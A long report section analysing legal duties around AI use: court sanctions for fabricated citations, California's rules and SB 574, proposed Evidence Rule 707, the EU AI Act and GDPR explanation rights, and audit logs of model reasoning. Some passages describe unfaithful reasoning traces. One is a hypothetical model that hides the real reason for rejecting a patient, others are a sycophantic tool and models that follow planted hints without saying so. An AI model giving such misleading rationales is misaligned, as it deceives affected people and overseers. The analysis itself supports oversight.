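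The court did not sanction the firm, although Delaware's Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for a partner's violation unless there are exceptional circumstances. The court drew on Opinion 512 and the state's supervision rule to ask whether the firm had made reasonable efforts to secure compliance. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023, set up a working group in 2024, and adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training by January 2026. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) confirms that the attorney was fined and the firm was not sanctioned.

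The firm escaped punishment because it had adopted sensible controls, though they had failed to stop the partner who chaired its AI subcommittee from ignoring its rules. It seems fair not to punish a firm for one lawyer's violation, but a firm that wants to know whether its controls work would have to sample its own briefs and check them.

### A default judgment, and a violation without a penalty

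Judges have wide discretion over the penalty. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain himself, his response contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he found cases through an internet search and never checked the citations himself. He put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but that did not count as an inquiry.

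In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits. She found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith because he was aware of a high probability that his method would produce false citations and used it anyway. She made that finding without deciding that he knew his citations were false. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

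In Mercante v. Tarzia, also decided in October 2026, the lawyer had cited a nonexistent case and admitted filing AI-found authorities without checking them. Judge Margo Brodie held that this violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction, as Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains. A magistrate judge had already decided to warn him rather than sanction him, and Brodie could overturn that decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. She added that she was not endorsing his conduct. Unlike the appeals court in Philadelphia, she called unchecked AI use a failure of competent representation.

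The cases ended differently mostly because of how the lawyers behaved after someone pointed out the errors. The way the AI tool produced those errors did not affect the outcomes.

In Leiske, in Mercante and in the Philadelphia case, the opposing side spotted the problem, and in Flycatcher the court awarded the fees to the lawyer who had reported the false citations. Failla reasoned that courts depend on such lawyers as AI citation errors spread. Opposing lawyers may catch errors in briefs, but they can't catch errors in an advice memo they never see.

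### The English approach

English courts have reached much the same position. In Ayinde v Haringey (2025), after lawyers had put fictitious authorities before the courts, the Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. The judges also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, which resembles the supervision duty the Delaware court applied to the firm in Leiske.

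Mr Kumar, a lawyer, later defended himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal against charges over a criminal conviction. His written answer cited authorities that did not exist or did not support his points. According to Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal*, the regulator pointed out the errors and directed him to the guidance in Ayinde. His correction, also drafted with AI, contained more false material.

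The tribunal struck the lawyer off and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lawyer Struck Off In First Disciplinary Case On AI Misuse*, would have done so for the false citations alone. The tribunal also said that the use of AI to produce them was "not necessary" to its conclusion. He would have breached the same duties by inventing the cases himself.

### California's rule amendments and its new statute

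In March 2026, a State Bar of California committee proposed new comments to six professional rules. The comment on competence would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used in representing a client, according to ABA Journal's *State Bar of California proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*.

After public comment, the committee revised the proposal in June. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the new version, which omits the phrase "independently review, verify". A lawyer would have to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of her use of AI, including inputs and outputs. The express duty to verify now concerns the authorities she cites to a court, a client or another party, and would require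 her to check that they exist and are accurate. The comment on candour adds that no authority may be fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.

This requirement is narrower than the one in the first draft. Suppose an AI tool summarizes a client's contracts and the summary cites no legal authority. The March wording plainly required the lawyer to verify the summary. Under the June wording, she would have to exercise judgment, which may well lead her to check it, but the comment doesn't require her to.

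The second comment period closed on August 6, and the amendments still appear to be pending. They would change only the comments to the rules, and they can't take effect unless the state's Supreme Court approves them.

The California Legislature moved faster than the committee. Its *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) became law on September 30 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output, which restores much of what the committee had dropped. Lawyers must also tell the court if they used generative AI for a document they submit.

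The statute also bars court filings from containing any citation that the responsible attorney has not personally verified, whatever its source. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) reads this to mean that the attorney can't rely solely on someone else's check. On that reading, even an accurate citation would violate the statute if only a paralegal had checked it, which makes California stricter than the Delaware court was in Leiske.

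Enforcement is gentler. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, explains that a party must give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing before moving for sanctions. The court cannot impose these sanctions on a represented client, so a client in California would not face them in a case like Flycatcher.

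The law doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law." Mondaq suggests that AI may do research and drafting as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. But selecting the cases that matter is part of both research and judgment, and an AI tool does this when it returns five cases out of fifty.

The rule for arbitrators, the private judges whom parties can agree to use instead of a court, is stricter in one respect. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Legislation Governing Lawyer AI Use*. They must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

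### When every citation is real

All these duties require the lawyer to check that the authority exists, that she has quoted it correctly and that it supports the proposition. Courts differ in how seriously they treat the third requirement. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, a New York magistrate judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations but did not count real cases whose holdings she had "completely mischaracterized," although he called such citations grossly misleading. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes his explanation. In Leiske, false descriptions of real cases were a large part of the violation.

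In the terms used for reasoning traces, these checks test validity, but only for the steps that cite something. The lawyer can do them with a law library, without access to the model. A court can test a lawyer's account by ordering copies of the cases. The Philadelphia lawyer admitted using AI after the court ordered copies, and Kumar had none to give.

When judges ask about process, they ask mainly about what people did. In Leiske, Will ordered the partner to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any attorney had read the cited text. A year earlier, in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), a self-represented man's motion had cited authorities that did not support his propositions. Will required him to submit a sworn statement with any future AI-assisted filing, identifying the tool and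 the passages it had written and confirming that a human had reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. She did not ask him to explain or preserve the tool's reasoning.

This restraint makes sense because a legal argument depends on public sources that the judge and the opponent can read. Nobody asks a junior lawyer what made her think of a case if she describes the case accurately. If courts accepted a model's reasoning as part of the inquiry, lawyers might also offer a well-written chain of thought instead of reading the decision. Rule 11 is similar to the reading of FDA's fourth criterion in which the "basis" of a recommendation is the evidence that supports it.

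This is probably the right approach for a filed brief, but it leaves some questions unexamined. Suppose a lawyer asks whether an earlier decision supports her argument, and the decision is real, the quotation is accurate and the holding does help her.

| Question about the answer | Does a duty make her check? |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist, and is the quotation accurate? | Yes |
| Does the decision support the proposition? | Yes |
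| Is the decision still good law? | Usually, as part of a reasonable inquiry |
| Did the search return a contrary decision that the answer left out? | Not expressly |
| Would the tool have given the same answer if the decision had gone the other way? | No |

The omitted decision is a problem of completeness. The ABA's model rule on candour requires a lawyer to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction, but only if she knows of it. If the contrary decision appears in the tool's action log but not in its answer, she may never learn of it. A careful lawyer would run her own search, and a court might find her inquiry unreasonable if she didn't. The candour rule would not require her to disclose a decision from another state that merely weakens her argument, even if she knew of it.

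Whether the tool would have given the same answer anyway is a question of faithfulness. It hardly matters in this case, because the lawyer has read the decision and it helps her. It matters more when she asks the tool how strong her client's case is. A tool that tends to agree with its user could find real support for a weak claim, quote it accurately and leave the client too hopeful. Every citation would pass a check, and the client might still turn down a good settlement.

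California's guidance comes closest to addressing this. It requires attorneys to keep control of strategic decisions and warns that agentic systems may shape those decisions by choosing which issues to pursue first. It doesn't explain how an attorney would notice this influence. She would have to compare the tool's answer with its log, or ask it the opposing side's question and see whether its answer changes.

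### Machine output as evidence

Courts would ask more about the AI system itself if a party offered its output as evidence. Before an expert witness gives an opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling her to show that the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If she relies on AI, the court can examine that reliance too.

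A party might avoid these requirements by offering the machine's output without an expert. For example, someone who operates a facial recognition program might testify to the match it found without knowing how the program works. In a malpractice case, a party might offer an AI diagnostic report that concludes a physician missed a diagnosis. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 tests to such evidence. It would not apply to a lawyer's use of AI to research or write a brief, because legal argument isn't evidence.

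The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. Proskauer summarizes the objections. The American Association for Justice thought the rule so broad that it could apply to location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others thought it too narrow because it doesn't help when a party denies that AI made the evidence. Some feared that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

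Judge Jesse Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed with those who wanted to wait. They said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

At its May 7, 2026 meeting, the committee reviewed the comments, considered several redrafts of the rule, and preferred one that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. This version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

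The explanatory note that goes with the draft lists what a court would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it
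- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works

This is closer to an audit than anything the lawyer's duties require. The question about similar circumstances could also reveal a problem like the one in the earlier hospital example, where the test results came only from patients with diabetes.

The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The note attributes the difficulty to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves. This is a poor description of a language model, which its developers train without being able to read what it has learned. Accepting error rates as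 evidence is more sensible, because measured accuracy on similar cases is better evidence of reliability than an explanation the model wrote about itself.

A party might still offer a chain of thought as proof of "how and why the process works." Neither the draft nor its note addresses such written reasoning. An opponent could fairly respond by citing the tests described earlier, in which models followed planted hints without mentioning them. To run similar tests on the system at issue, the opponent would need access to it, and the note treats that access as something to consider, not a right.

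Rule 707 is not in force. In May the advisory committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment. It planned to have technology experts and others examine the draft at its October meeting and help it decide whether a rule is needed at all. The Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees, took no action on Rule 707 at its meeting of June 3 and 4. The October meeting could not by itself have brought the rule into force, because the advisory committee had already agreed that the revised draft would need another round of public comment. For now, a judge who wants to test AI evidence offered without an expert must use the existing rules.

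### Prompts and logs in litigation

An auditor checking how someone used an AI system would start with the prompts and replies. In litigation, the other side may also seek them in discovery, the stage at which each party can demand relevant documents from the other unless a privilege protects them.

The Delaware Court of Chancery relied on a chief executive's ChatGPT records in Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, decided on March 16, 2026. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought a studio for $500 million and promised another $250 million if the studio met revenue targets. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* reports the court's finding that Krafton's chief executive followed guidance from ChatGPT to breach the agreement. According to Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026), the company had dismissed key executives without cause and taken control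 of the studio to avoid the extra payment. The chat records were evidence of what the chief executive wanted and what advice he saw, and the court didn't need to know why the model had given that advice.

*From Signal to ChatGPT* (2026), by Richards, Layton & Finger, the firm in Leiske, uses Krafton and United States v. Heppner to warn about discovery. In Heppner, a federal judge in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI tool. The tool was not a lawyer, and the defendant had not used it at his lawyers' direction.

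The case for protecting lawyers' own prompts is stronger. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a copyright case, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers were protected work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. Neither decision binds other courts, and the result may depend on who wrote the prompt, why, and whether the service kept it confidential.

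The most informative logs for auditing legal AI tools are often the hardest to obtain. A lawyer's research session contains her questions, the cases the tool found and the ones it left out, but it may also reveal her strategy and her client's secrets. California's new statute allows a lawyer to enter confidential information into a generative AI system only if access is restricted to her and to authorized people who also have a duty of confidentiality. An outside evaluator would presumably have to accept that duty before reading real sessions, or work with invented client files instead.

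Deleting the logs is also risky. Richards, Layton & Finger describe another case in which messages were missing and the court found that the people responsible had acted recklessly. The court presumed certain facts against the defendants and required clear and convincing evidence to rebut them. If courts treat AI chats like other messages, a firm that lets them expire after a dispute begins could face the same penalty.

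A lawyer may also need the log to protect herself. In Leiske, the court gave the partner two weeks to produce a timeline of how and when he had used the tool, and a lawyer without records would have to write one from memory.

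## What European law requires by way of explanation and records

Two European Union laws cover explanations and records for AI decision support. The AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, requires logs, instructions and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. It also gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to information about automated decisions that use their personal data.

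The AI Act usually treats the anticoagulation assistant as high-risk, but not a law firm's research tool. It still gives the patient no right to an explanation of the assistant's recommendation. The GDPR comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, but its provisions on this mostly apply when no professional makes the decision.

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Hospitals and courts are normally deployers.

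A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies if the system is a product regulated by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I includes the EU's medical device rules, which generally place software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. Software in those classes needs a certificate from an independent assessor called a notified body, so the anticoagulation assistant would normally be high-risk. The AI Act has no exemption like FDA's "independent review" test, under which a clinician's ability to check the software can help take it out of device regulation.

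Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

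The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission would apply these categories. A tool that drafts the reasons for a judgment is high-risk even if a judge reviews every word, because human involvement doesn't change the tool's purpose. But a provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the tool only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. For example, a tool is exempt if it compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems to have missed, but not if it also suggests how to answer them. Systems that profile people can't be exempt.

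### Why a law firm's research assistant usually falls outside

Whether point 8(a) applies depends on whom the tool is intended for. The Commission's draft excludes systems intended for parties and their lawyers, because neither acts on behalf of a judicial authority. A lawyer can therefore ask an AI tool whether an earlier decision supports her argument without using a high-risk system.

If a provider sells the same software to judges, it is probably high-risk. The European Commission's draft classes tools that select precedents by analysing the facts of a case as high-risk, but not tools that only search by keyword or area of law. The boundary between the two is unclear. The draft says that a tool which identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarizes the text is likely to be high-risk, but it exempts a public case-law database that answers searches in ordinary language and summarizes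 the results, because these are narrow procedural tasks.

The user's role can also change the classification. A court-appointed expert who uses AI to analyse a case may be acting on the court's behalf, unlike a party's own expert. A tool intended for arbitrators may be high-risk, although a lawyer who sits as an arbitrator could freely use a similar tool when representing a client.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission extended its consultation to July 23, 2026, according to Salgado Areias and Sousa Costa's *Classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), and *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expects a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on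 the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), points out. But the exclusion for lawyers is unlikely to disappear, because it follows from the wording of point 8(a) itself.

One can reasonably argue for treating judges and lawyers differently, because an opponent or a judge can correct an error in a lawyer's brief, while a party can get a judge's error corrected only by appealing. But a client who relies on an advice memo has no opponent or judge to catch its errors, and the AI Act does not require a log or an explanation of what the tool did. The firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level of understanding.

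### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The new dates depend on why a system is classed as high-risk.

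| System | Route to high-risk status | Main duties apply from | Explanation right under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that helps a judge apply the law | Annex III, point 8(a) | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| Emergency patient triage system | Annex III, point 5(d) | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| Treatment software that needs a notified body | Article 6(1) and Annex I | August 2, 2028 | No |
| Law firm's research assistant | Usually none | None | No |

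The Act will apply to systems already on the market at those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, and this should include tools for courts. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model can change both the product's answers and the reasons for them.

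The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and into sector-specific rules. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed a similar change for medical devices in a separate revision of the device rules. The Omnibus did not make that change, so medical devices are still subject to the Act's main duties.

However, a new provision lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the limits. The articles on logs, instructions and oversight are among those it can limit, so manufacturers of clinical software can't yet be sure how much of each will apply to them. The provision doesn't cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

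### Logs, instructions and oversight

The Omnibus left the wording of the following duties unchanged.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

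For clinical and judicial systems, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain or mention chains of thought, so a provider could argue that inputs, outputs, errors and tool calls are enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that they are not, because many serious failures come from how people and systems work together, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises. That is a sensible reason to record what the clinician did with a recommendation, but it is a more ambitious reading of Article 12, which covers events relevant to its purposes and leaves providers to work out which those are.

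The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs under the provider's control. Six months is short for clinical work, where a patient who starts an anticoagulant may have a serious bleed a year later, and a patient wrongly left without one may have a stroke after several years. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may meet the minimum and still have no logs to examine when the harm appears. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose gives a regulator some basis for demanding longer retention.

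Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. The instructions cover:

- the intended purpose and the expected accuracy
- known circumstances that may create risks
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- the measures for human oversight
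- how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant

Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This seems to require providers to describe the explanation features they offer, but not to build any particular one. A provider that offers a chain of thought would have to describe it, and could hardly do so honestly without saying that the text may not show why the system gave its answer. The instructions are the same for every patient, though, as were the source attributes that ONC abolished.

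Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. The article mentions interpretation tools that overseers might use, but it sets no test of whether those tools accurately represent the system's reasoning.

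Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system in use. If a hospital has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital that discovered its anticoagulation assistant was adding a point for age to every 58-year-old would probably have to take these steps.

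Testing for such errors often requires access to a language model that belongs to another company. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a treatment adviser can become the provider. Under the European Parliament and Council's new wording, the chatbot's developer must then disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, a restriction many developers will presumably add to their terms.

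National authorities will supervise most clinical and judicial systems. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to explain their systems and preserve data. This power is part of the Office's exclusive supervision, which generally does not cover medical devices and systems for the administration of justice when they run on the provider's own general-purpose model.

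### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only part of the AI Act that entitles an affected person to an explanation of an individual decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

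Recital 171, part of the Act's introductory text, describes decisions based "mainly" on the AI output, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*. Article 86 of the Act doesn't contain that word. A court that relied on the recital could deny an explanation to someone whose judge treated the output as one consideration among several.

A person who meets the conditions can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken." Suppose a judge used a drafting tool in deciding a tenant's case. The judgment should already give the main elements of her decision, so the tenant would mostly learn what the tool did, such as whether it found the precedents or wrote the first draft. The wording does not expressly require the court to explain how the tool chose those precedents. *Consumers right to explanation under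 AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, an umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. For some challenges, the tenant would need to know what the tool left out.

It is also doubtful that anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2, 2027. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. Yet the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, and systems sold before then are covered only if their design later changes or a public authority uses them.

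### The patient whose doctor used a device

Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems. It gives no right to an explanation to a man whose physician prescribed an anticoagulant on the advice of an AI system regulated as a medical device. Article 26 also does not require the hospital to tell him that it used AI, because that duty is limited to Annex III systems too.

Annex III of the AI Act lists some health-related systems, including those for emergency patient triage and for pricing health insurance. If a triage system puts a patient at the back of the queue in an emergency department, this listing gives him the right to ask the hospital for an explanation, whether or not the system is also a medical device. He has no such right if an unlisted system recommends a drug that could make him bleed.

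One defence of this difference is that national law on informed consent requires the man's physician to explain the treatment and its risks. She can explain why she prescribed the drug, but she can't tell him whether the software took his diabetes into account unless she has checked. Consent law may not require her to mention the software.

He may have more success asking for his records. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles him to a copy of his personal data, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that patients can have a first copy of their medical records free of charge. If the hospital stored a reasoning trace about him, he could probably obtain it, subject to other people's rights. He would still have no assurance that the trace was complete, valid or faithful.

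### The data-protection route

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also lets anyone subject to an automated decision request meaningful information about the logic involved.

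Decision support usually falls outside these rules because a professional makes the decision. But a professional's approval may not be enough to exempt it. In SCHUFA (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to grant a contract. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement also counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

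It isn't settled how SCHUFA applies to a hospital. A patient could argue that physicians who accept nearly every recommendation are drawing strongly on the software, and the hospital's log of accepted and rejected recommendations would be good evidence. But a high acceptance rate could also mean the software is usually right. The patient would have a stronger case if they showed that physicians had accepted obvious errors, or had approved recommendations too quickly to have read them.

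The leading case on what "meaningful information" requires is Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that assessment, but it cited trade secrets. After years of proceedings, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information she was entitled to.

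The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The company must provide this explanation however complex the system is. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

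The Court also suggested that, in a case of profiling, the company might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the terms used for reasoning traces, this is the outcome of a counterfactual test.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

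### Would a plausible rationale be enough?

No court has ruled on whether a rationale written by a language model satisfies this standard, so what follows is analysis. Suppose a hospital, with the patients' explicit consent, lets a model decide which men with atrial fibrillation to invite to an anticoagulation clinic, and nobody reviews its choices. A 58-year-old man whose only other condition is hypertension gets no invitation. When he asks why, the model writes that his stroke-risk score is 1 and that the clinic invites men who score 2 or more. The score is correct, and the threshold is the clinic's policy. But the model rejected him because his notes mention missed appointments, and it would have done so even if diabetes had raised his score to 2.

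The rationale is plausible and valid but unfaithful. It probably fails the Court's standard, because the scoring rule was not the principle the model "actually applied" to him. It also prevents him from contesting the decision. He might be able to show that the hospital had sent his appointment letters to an old address, but he doesn't know that the appointments mattered.

The hospital might reply that the Court was considering a credit score, and that "procedure and principles" means a general account of the system, not the cause of each output. It would then be enough to say that the model reads the patient's notes and compares them with a guideline. This argument has some merit, since the Court didn't want people to receive a description of every step. But the Court did want the person to understand how the company had used her data, and the general account would leave out the patient's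 missed appointments.

A harder objection is that nobody can directly observe the principles a language model applied. If the standard required certainty about them, no one could use a language model for fully automated decisions of this kind. The Court gave no sign of intending that, but it also refused to accept complexity as an excuse. The most workable reading is probably that the hospital must seriously try to find out what its model relies on, and must not present an untested rationale as the explanation.

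The hospital could do this by varying the data, as the Court suggested. It could add diabetes to the man's record and run the model several times, then remove the missed appointments and run it again. It could then tell him in two sentences which change affected the result. He would not need the chain of thought, which might be too long to count as concise. But the hospital would have to run the test itself. If it only asked the model what would have happened with diabetes, the answer might be based on the clinic's policy, which would make it wrong.

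An unfaithful trace would be less of an obstacle to satisfying Article 86, because the article requires deployers to explain their own decisions. If a judge reads the precedents a tool suggests, agrees with them and explains why, she has given the main elements of her decision, even if the tool chose those precedents for another reason. She would still have to describe the tool's role truthfully. If she copied the tool's rationale without checking the cases, presenting it as her own reasoning would be misleading.

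The man in the example is unlikely to discover the problem himself, because the letter he receives looks consistent and correct. A data protection authority can investigate and demand access to the hospital's information. To repeat the decision, it would need the same version of the model and the man's record as it stood on the day of the decision. Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR don't mention keeping either, although the regulation's general duty to be able to demonstrate compliance may require it.

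## What record of its reasoning a system can keep

A hospital can usually keep everything that goes into a language model and everything that comes out, except the model's full reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw chain of thought from customers of their hosted models and offer a summary instead. An evaluator who reruns the anticoagulation assistant to repeat a decision needs the exact input and the same model, but not the old chain of thought. Without the raw text, however, it is harder to check whether the summary is complete, since the raw text may mention considerations that the summary leaves out.

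### What exists after one query

If a physician asks the assistant about the 58-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes, the hospital, the vendor that built the assistant, and the developer of the language model inside it may each hold part of the record.

| Record | Who holds it | Can the hospital get it? | What a later auditor could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and patient data | The vendor, and for a time the model developer | Yes, if the software saves the text it sent | What the model was told |
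| Retrieved documents | The vendor | Yes, if the software saves the passages | Which version of a guideline the model was given |
| Tool calls | Whoever runs the tool, usually the vendor | Usually | Which searches and calculations ran, and their results |
| Raw chain of thought | The model developer, though the vendor may get an encrypted copy | Not from the three largest developers | Almost nothing beyond its length |
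| Summary of the reasoning | The vendor, if it asked for one | Yes | Another model's account of the reasoning |
| Final answer | The vendor and the hospital | Yes | What the physician saw, if the software saved the screen |
| Model version and settings | The vendor and the model developer | The name and settings, but not the model itself | Whether a rerun uses the same system, in part |

The hospital's access to most of these depends on its contract with the vendor, and the same is true of a law firm that buys an AI research assistant.

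The most useful item is the exact text that the software sent to the model. A long chart may not fit, or may cost too much to send, so the software often selects entries from it. In the flawed trace described earlier, the model left out the man's diabetes. If the saved text includes diabetes, the fault is probably in the model. If not, the fault is in the software that selected the entries, and replacing the model wouldn't help. An auditor can't settle this from the chart, because it doesn't show which entries the software selected and staff may have changed it since.

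Retrieved documents also change. An auditor who follows a link to the European guideline on atrial fibrillation will now find the 2024 version, which uses a different score from the previous version. The vendor therefore has to save the passage the system retrieved or an identifier for the exact edition it came from.

Tool calls are easier to record. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that when a model calls a function the customer has defined, the customer's own application runs it. A vendor that builds on the model can therefore log the request and the result itself. For a tool that runs on the model developer's servers, such as a hosted web search, the vendor depends on what the developer reports.

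Recording a model's name may not be enough to identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same undated name for the model and for its default snapshot, the specific version that answers a request. If OpenAI changed the model behind that name, a log containing only the name would not show the change. A vendor should at least record the time of each request, so that an auditor can compare it with any changes the developer announces.

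An auditor who reruns a case with identical inputs may get a different answer. Customers could once make a model's output less random by lowering its temperature setting. OpenAI no longer accepts that setting for GPT-6 models while reasoning is on, and current Claude models accept only the default value, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI also doesn't return the probabilities that the model assigned to alternative words, which could have suggested how close it came to a different recommendation. The auditor has to run each case several times and count how often each answer appears.

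None of these records covers the physician's own thinking. In *From Consumption to Reflection*, a proposal without data, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that no audit trail captures how a model's output shapes a professional's reasoning. A hospital can log whether the physician accepted the recommendation and how long the page was open, but only she can record why she agreed with it.

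### Who withholds the chain of thought

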